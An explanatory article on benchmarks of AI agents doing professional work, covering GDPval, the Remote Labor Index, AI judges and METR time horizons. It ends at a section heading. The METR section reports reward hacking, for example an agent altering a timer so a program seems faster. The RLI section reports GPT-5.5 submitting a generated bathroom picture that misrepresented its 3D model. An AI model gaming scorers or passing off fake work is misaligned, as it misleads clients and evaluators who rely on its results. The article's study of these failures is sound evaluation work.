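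Some of these failures were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had black squares in place of characters, which any office worker would have noticed on opening the file. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told the model to convert its documents into images and look at them before submitting. The model then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%, so the model evidently missed many errors even when it looked at its slides.

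Mistakes can range from a badly formatted slide to a wrong diagnosis that kills someone, so the researchers also asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks it had lost to a professional. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that an employer could have used the work although the professional's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. Catastrophic work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud, or suggesting something that would cause physical injury. In another 23% of cases, the second expert disagreed with the first and thought the model's work was better.

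The 3% is a share of GPT-5's losses. Since it lost at most 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic work made up a little under 2% of everything it produced. If a firm sent out 100 of these deliverables a week without checking them, one or two would be catastrophic. Newer models probably do better, but the win rate alone can't confirm this, because it counts every loss equally.

Some newer tests account for how serious an error is. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. This seems a better way to score legal work, since one invented case in an otherwise excellent brief can still get a lawyer into serious trouble. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK.

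### Reviewing the work, and redoing it

A model that wins 39% of the time could still be useful if a professional checked its work and redid the bad part. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how much time this would save. Let H be the time a professional takes to do the task, M the time the model takes, R the time a professional needs to review the model's work, and w the model's win rate. If the professional tries the model once, and does the whole task herself when the result is not good enough, the expected time is

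T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and w was 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12. This is far below 90 because the professional spends almost two hours on every review and then still has to do 61% of the tasks.

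| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | Review, one try | Review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o made the professional slower. Trying a model first saves time only if the time to run it and review its output is less than its win rate multiplied by the time the professional would take to do the task alone. With GPT-5's times, the win rate must be above 28%. Below that, the professional loses more time reviewing bad results than they save on good ones.

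By the same formula, if GPT-5's times stayed the same but its win rate rose to 74%, the speed-up would be about 1.85. Even at a win rate of 100%, it would be only about 3.6, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable. Most of the potential gain comes from skipping the review, which an employer can do only if they know that the win rate is high and that the remaining failures are tolerable.

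The last column of the table is for a professional who keeps asking the model to try again until it produces something good. The estimate is probably optimistic in one respect, because it applies the average win rate to every task. If a model always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the rest, trying again would be a waste of time. The researchers point out that the estimate is too pessimistic in other respects, because a professional would improve her instructions after a bad result and review the second attempt faster.

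GDPval also acknowledges that its calculation ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is never wrong, which seems at least as serious a problem. The experts who graded GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a real reviewer would presumably accept some bad work and redo some good work. But the calculation is also slightly biased against the models, because it leaves out the cost of reviewing people's work, which managers often do.

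### How the Remote Labor Index works

GDPval's tasks are based on real work, but professionals wrote them for the test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead collected projects that freelancers had already completed. They recruited 358 freelancers through the freelancing website Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They added some projects from other sources, then checked and filtered the collection down to 240. Each project consists of the brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's deliverable.

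The Remote Labor Index's projects are much bigger than GDPval's tasks. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. Together, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. One project, which took 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another was to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for specified instruments.

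The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. It also excludes anything evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the code that runs on a website's server. This last rule removes much of the programming that models do best and leaves a lot of video, 3D design, architecture and audio.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. Each judges whether the AI's version does what the brief asked at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

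In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Most of the six were cheap, so at the freelancers' prices Manus would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. Across all the agents, the successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

Many of the failures were crude. Nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupted or empty files, and about 36% were incomplete. For one project that required an eight-minute video, the AI produced only eight seconds. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one picture to the next. The most common problem was poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes, which affected 46% of deliverables.

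The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision and agreed with one another 94% of the time. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because both evaluators would reject nearly everything even if each passed a random 2.5% of projects, and they would still agree about 95% of the time. But most of the early results were poor enough that an evaluator could quickly see a professional would not have sent them. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets better.

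### A floor plan with a fake bathroom

A client in one RLI project supplied a scanned plan from the land registry, photographs of the site and some measurements. The brief asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally build a 3D model of the room from the measurements, add materials and lighting, and have software compute a picture, called a render. The render is then evidence about the design, because a bath that fits in the render will also fit in the room if the model follows the measurements.

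The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives the mid-2026 results, shows what three newer models did with this brief. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture did not show the 3D model submitted with it, which was a misshapen block without any surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might have approved it and given a builder a design that didn't exist.

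The model produced something that looked like the requested result but skipped the work that would have made it useful, and the only way to discover this is to open the 3D file. This failure is worse than an ugly render, which would at least have made the problem visible to the client, and it has nothing to do with how hard bathrooms are to draw.

Claude Fable 5 did better on the same project, with the most accurate plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three. It also did well on a brief to redesign an engagement ring. The client wanted the rectangular "emerald-cut" stone replaced with a marquise (a pointed oval), and asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of the earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded design that a professional jeweller would not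 have delivered. The Center shows three Fable 5 deliverables, these two and an advertisement for a tree-care company, and judges that none would pass as finished work.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Overall, Fable 5 had an automation rate of 15.8%, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Center's figure for Fable 5 amounts to 38 of 240 projects, and Scale AI, the data company that helped build the index, lists the same result in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, from an earlier listing. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error on the 15.8% would be nearly five percentage points either way. The ranking dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini Neon were released, so the best current models may well score higher.

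Part of the rise from 2.5% came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. The original budget was $30 per project. By mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per piece of text processed.

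The agents also worked in a worker-critic loop. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so when the worker agent finishes a deliverable, a critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center reports that the loop improves results and lets extra spending produce better work, though it gives no figure for the improvement.

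But better conditions don't seem to explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software when it scored about 4%. In mid-2026, Opus 4.8 also had the new scaffold, yet it passed about half as many projects as Fable 5. Fable 5 had a larger budget, so the comparison is imperfect, but the simplest explanation is that Fable 5 is a much better model.

Using Fable 5 might not save money. At an average freelancer's fee of $633, a 15.8% chance of avoiding the fee is worth about $100. If an attempt used the whole $150 budget, the client would lose about $50 on average, before paying anyone to check the work. This may soon change, because many attempts cost less than the maximum and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall. A client could also do better by sending the model only the kinds of project it is good at.

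### Why an AI judge fails

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge. The judge, an advanced agent, opened both deliverables in the proper applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned its strictness on four older models until it passed about 3% of their projects, as human evaluators had. Then they applied it to two models it had never assessed.

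| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Even if it passed every project that people had passed, about two-thirds of the work it accepted from GPT-5.5 and more than half of the work it accepted from Opus 4.8 was work that people had rejected.

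The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes much the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open a 3D file in the right program, turn the object around and look behind it, and current agents are weak at this kind of computer use. For example, a judge has to inspect the geometry to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom is fake. If it can't reliably operate the software, it may accept the bathroom because the picture looks good.

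The tuning probably made matters worse. Older models failed in obvious ways, with corrupted files and missing parts, and a judge can learn to reject those failures without learning to detect subtler ones. When newer models stop making the obvious mistakes, their work passes even when it has subtler flaws. If this is right, the judge will need retuning against human decisions whenever a better model comes out, which removes much of the reason to use it.

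GDPval also has an automated grader. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. These rates don't measure whether the grader's errors lean in one direction, as those of the RLI's automated grader did, heavily towards passing bad work. OpenAI does not treat its grader as a full substitute for experts.

AI judges are still accurate enough to help a developer tell whether a new version of a model is better than the last. The RLI judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The worker-critic loop may succeed where the AI judge fails because a critic that finds one real fault improves the deliverable, even if it misses three others. A judge that misses three faults passes a bad project, so an employer who wants to stop checking the work needs a judge that catches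 them.

### Longer projects are not harder

In GDPval, the models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. This fits the expectation that an AI will fail more often on longer projects because they have more steps to get wrong, as in the earlier example of booking a trip.

The Center grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It concluded that a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, is not a sensible summary of how models perform on this work.

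The Center's examples help to explain why. A skilled musician can transcribe a short piece fairly quickly, and a tester can soon find out whether a video game is playable, but current models can't do either. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, and models finish some of it in minutes. In a mixed collection like this, success depends mainly on whether the model has the necessary skill, and how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to that. GDPval's tasks are more alike, since most involve research and writing, and among similar tasks the longer ones naturally offer more chances to go wrong.

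The evidence for a flat line is not very strong, because Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 of the 240 projects. Dividing the projects into four equal groups by length would leave only nine or ten successes in each, so a few lucky results could hide a moderate decline, though a steep one would be hard to miss.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the RLI, although the two tests have similar standards. Both use human judges to compare the model's work with a professional's. The model was also the same, although the two teams gave it different tools. Brand and Burnham attribute the RLI's low scores partly to the length of its projects and partly to a general weakness of AI models at work that involves images, sound and video. The Center later found that length made little difference, which suggests that the second reason matters much more.

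A third test, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks are shorter than GDPval's, but the agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly research and writing, 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
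| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts, made hard for models | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
| Judge | Human experts | AI, using a list of required facts | Human evaluators |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The last row is already out of date. *APEX Benchmarks*, a page by Mercor, the company that runs APEX-Agents, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on version 1.1 of the test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the version changed, but a rise from 30% to 75% would be remarkable even if easier tasks or better tools accounted for a third of it. Irrelevant files evidently aren't much of an obstacle any more, at least when researchers plant them.

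The two main tests therefore seem to measure different abilities accurately. GDPval shows that models are good at producing documents and spreadsheets when someone has explained exactly what is needed. The RLI shows that they are still bad at most work that has to look or sound right, but are improving fast. Neither score measures the share of all remote work that AI can do, because, as Brand and Burnham remark, the RLI covers only a small part of remote labour and GDPval only a small part of GDP.

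### What a perfect score would mean

Brand and Burnham argue that even a model that scored 100% on all three tests couldn't replace whole professions, because the tasks are well specified and self-contained. In each test the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. The instructions don't change halfway through, and the model never has to ask what the client meant or know, for example, that the company has stopped dealing with a certain supplier.

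An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues supports this argument. They shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled particularly to work out the missing context. Working out missing context is a large part of an employee's job, because a supervisor who fully specified every task would already have done much of the work.

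Brand and Burnham expect that models with high scores would change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. This fits the review-and-redo calculation, in which review takes up a growing share of the professional's remaining time as the model improves. An employer might need fewer people for the same amount of work, but would still need some.

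The work clients pay for also changes after a benchmark is made. Most of the RLI projects with known dates are from the five years before the test. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting, that clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and that projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe this, but it would be surprising if clients kept ordering the same things from freelancers once software could make some of them. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such changes matter less for AI than for earlier machines. A calculator couldn't learn the jobs that human calculators moved on to, but an AI with general enough skills to do all of today's remote work could probably learn tomorrow's. That seems right for a system that could do all of today's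 remote work, but it is less reassuring for one that does 16%, or one whose developers have trained it on tasks very like those in the test.

One way to test Brand and Burnham's argument is to give models the work of an actual organisation, as Epoch AI did with its own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context themselves, and Epoch holds them to the standards it expects of its employees. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried something similar in February, the AI failed every task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average.

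This 65% is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, so it includes partial credit, as Astra's OSWorld score does. A research plan can earn most of the points and still omit the one comparison that makes the study worth doing, and a colleague then has to find and fix the gap.

OpenAI made larger claims for its next model, advertising "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The work of one research organisation is a small sample, and Epoch set the standard itself. Still, an employer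 considering replacing a worker would have to apply some such standard, and would learn more from trying the models on her own company's work than from any score in the table.

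## Long software tasks: METR's time horizons

An employer can't tell from a score such as 65% how big a piece of work she can hand over to a model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", or two working days. Models fail more of METR's tasks as the tasks get longer. Project length made little difference to success in the Remote Labor Index, but its projects vary much more than METR's tasks.

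### How METR measures a horizon

The current test suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take more than a day. Each task is self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the result.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A review of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds that people earned extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so a task that takes one person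 an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

It then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

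Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. METR put it at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, less than a fifth of the model's 50% horizon.

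A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

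A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon on an older version of the suite was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the first group if they knew in advance which tasks were in it, but they can't tell this from the time horizon.

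### From four minutes to sixteen hours

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Later models have done rather better.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | |
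| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Most of these figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the o3 figure comes from METR's original study. These models are all older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current systems probably have longer horizons.

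The horizon's measured growth rate depends a lot on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results on his website, gives doubling times of 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues for about three and a half months, but predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. In one year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month one by 8, and a three-and-a-half-month one by almost 11.

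Uncertainty about the newest models makes it harder to choose between these rates. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5 hours, the doubling time is 5.6 months, and if it is 66 hours, the doubling time is 3.5 months. METR's estimate is steadier because it fits the trend to many models, but any claim that progress has recently accelerated still depends heavily on the newest points.

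### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails as well as many that it completes. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. The "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is therefore an unstable lower bound, which could change substantially if three or four results on the longest tasks were different. Lee reports that David Rein, who works at METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

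The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Timing people on such tasks is hard because someone has to invent a task that no model has seen, then pay several skilled people to spend days on it, and some of them will fail. A commenter quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that the incomplete set of human times for METR's two main task collections took several researcher-years.

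With so little data, the estimates depend more on how they are analysed. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times more thoroughly. METR's method ignores people who failed. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up, METR records a four-hour task, even though it is harder than one that all three finish in four hours. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Errors in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in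 either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor would change all the horizons by that factor and leave their growth rate the same. ErnestScribbler notes that the growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR is too strict with the models, and proposes comparing them with people's actual success rate on the same tasks instead of with a fixed 50%. Suppose 40% of skilled people finish an eight-hour task and a model finishes it 45% of the time. By METR's definition the task is beyond the model's horizon, even though the model is better at it than the people are. This is a fair point about who is more capable, but it is less useful to an employer, who can usually give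 a hard task to a colleague who has done one like it before.

Equal steps on METR's time scale may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder than shorter ones. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly within this easier range, so on Fithian's account the progress since then is more impressive than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

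### What 99% would require

A worker who failed at half of her two-day assignments would not keep her job. The time horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher is therefore more relevant to whether AI could replace her, but METR doesn't report it.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every unit of a task's length, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

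P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, the agent has a 4.2% chance of ruining the task in each hour's worth of work. An employer can turn the formula round to find how long a task may be if it has to succeed at a given rate. The next table does this, and compares the results with a logistic curve drawn through Mythos Preview's two published points, 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

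| Success rate required | Longest task, constant chance of failure | Longest task, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 16 seconds |

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. To do an eight-hour day's work with 99% reliability, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 14 working weeks by Ord's formula, or about 46 by the logistic curve.

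These numbers are rough extrapolations. Both columns start from 16 hours, which is a lower bound, and using the ends of its confidence interval instead gives a 99% horizon of anywhere from 7 to 48 minutes under Ord's formula. His model also predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, well above METR's 3.1. The most likely reason is that the AI cannot do some tasks, however short they are, so shortening tasks helps less than the formula implies. GPT-5, for example, could not complete a third of the medium-length tasks. The logistic curve matches METR's 50% and 80% horizons only because those two points determine its shape.

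Nobody has tested either formula at 99%. METR says this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on whether any of the tasks were broken. If two tasks in every hundred have a faulty scoring program, even a perfect model scores 98%, and its 99% horizon comes out as zero. The 4-minute and 14-minute horizons also both lie inside Fithian's flat stretch. If a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 4-minute one, a tiny change in the success rate could move the 99% horizon from one to the other.

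The assumption of a constant chance of failure is most doubtful for agents that catch their own errors. In Ord's model, the first serious mistake ends the attempt. An actual agent may run its program, see it crash and repair it, losing only some time. An agent that did this well would complete more long tasks than the formula predicts. Running several agents and letting them vote can also reduce errors. But an agent that misreads the instructions at the start may build on that mistake for hours, and working longer won't correct it.

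The stakes are easier to see with short tasks than with long ones. The accounts clerk's payments take about two minutes each. If payments were like METR's software tasks, Ord's formula would predict about 14 wrong payments for a system that makes 10,000 a day, and the logistic curve would predict about 54. Both are far fewer than the 500 that a 95% success rate would produce, but at €40,000 each, even 14 wrong payments would total about €560,000 a day.

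### Runs in which the model cheats

Some models pass METR's tasks by tricking the scoring program. An agent asked to make a program run faster, for example, might alter the timer instead. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before deciding on the score.

How cheating is scored can affect a model's measured horizon more than its ability does. In June 2026 METR published three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and didn't regard the figures as robust. In a made-up example, a model does 60 runs on tasks of the same length, succeeding honestly in 20, failing honestly in 20 and cheating in 20. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If its success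 rate fell with task length as slowly as Mythos Preview's, its horizon would be about five times as long under the most lenient scoring as under the strictest.

METR normally scores cheating runs as zero. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that a model may cheat on a task it could have solved properly, so a zero can hide real ability from someone who wants to know how capable, or how dangerous, the model is. For someone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised, zero seems right, and perhaps too high. A customer will notice if a model fails to speed up a program, but may not if the model alters the timer so that the records show the program is fast. GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't exist was misleading in a similar way.

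Scoring can also be unfair to models. Metavert mentions cases from January 2026 in which agents lost marks for aiming at a score threshold stated in their instructions.

### Code that passes the tests

Even when an AI doesn't cheat, its code can pass every automatic test and still be code nobody wants. It may be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or solve the problem in a way that will cause trouble later. METR has compared the automatic tests with the judgement of *maintainers*, the people who decide whether to accept changes to a shared program.

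In a small study in 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests, but METR judged that none was ready to use as is. A later study used SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed its tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

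Maintainers also reject people's work, and a human programmer would normally read their comments and try again. The models in both studies are now out of date. The finding still matters for time horizons, because a horizon based on tests is an upper limit on the horizon for code that maintainers would accept. If half of the passing solutions were unacceptable at every task length, a model that passed every test would produce acceptable code only 50% of the time, and a less than perfect model would have no 50% horizon for acceptable code. The real proportion surely varies with the task, and newer models may write tidier code.

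Automatic scoring is one of several ways METR's tasks are easier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists others that METR concedes: the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes carry a penalty in few tasks. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The criticism of the tasks is strong, and the lack of penalties matters especially for anyone who handles payments. But the conclusion goes too far, because ErnestScribbler's check shows that an unrepresentative group would distort the horizons much more than the trend.

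### Horizons on real research work

OpenAI has measured its agents on tasks from its own research. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Mythos Preview's curve would predict about 80% on a three-hour task. The models are different, but Mythos Preview dates from the spring, and OpenAI's October models were presumably not much weaker.

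Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Since METR hadn't measured the newest models, he used extrapolations of its chart, which probably account for part of the gap. Another part arises because METR's times are for people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee does the same work much faster. METR once found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might therefore count as two days or more on METR's scale.

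That explanation can't account for a difference in growth, and Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's published averages fit this. If the tasks are taken to be roughly three and six hours long, a logistic curve through the two success rates for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. October's rates give a little over two hours at 50%, but only 16 minutes at 80%. The calculation is crude, because it relies on two averages a month and extends the curve to shorter tasks than they cover. If it is roughly right, the agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so on METR's own tasks,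 but that may not be true of real research work.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR has been trying to measure more than clean software tasks. In July 2026 it introduced the *expenditure horizon*, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the budget above which a person gets more improvement for the money than an AI agent does. METR tested six models on a project to speed up the training of a small language model, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. On 5 November METR reported that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

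Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizon chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, which is the kind of work its own staff do, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

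Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how people evaluate AI, told MIT Technology Review that these results didn't surprise him. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and judging whether a research direction is worth a year of someone's time isn't such a problem. Developers have also had less practice training models for such work, which may explain part of the gap. But an employer can't assume that a model with a two-day horizon in software has even a one-hour horizon in deciding what the software should do.

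## The same task run again: Princeton's tests of agent reliability

An average success rate can hide a mix of tasks that a model always completes and tasks it always fails, as METR found with GPT-5. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University ran 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks. They also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were. They concluded that success rates had risen rapidly over two years, but reliability had improved only slightly.

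### Two ways to score 50%

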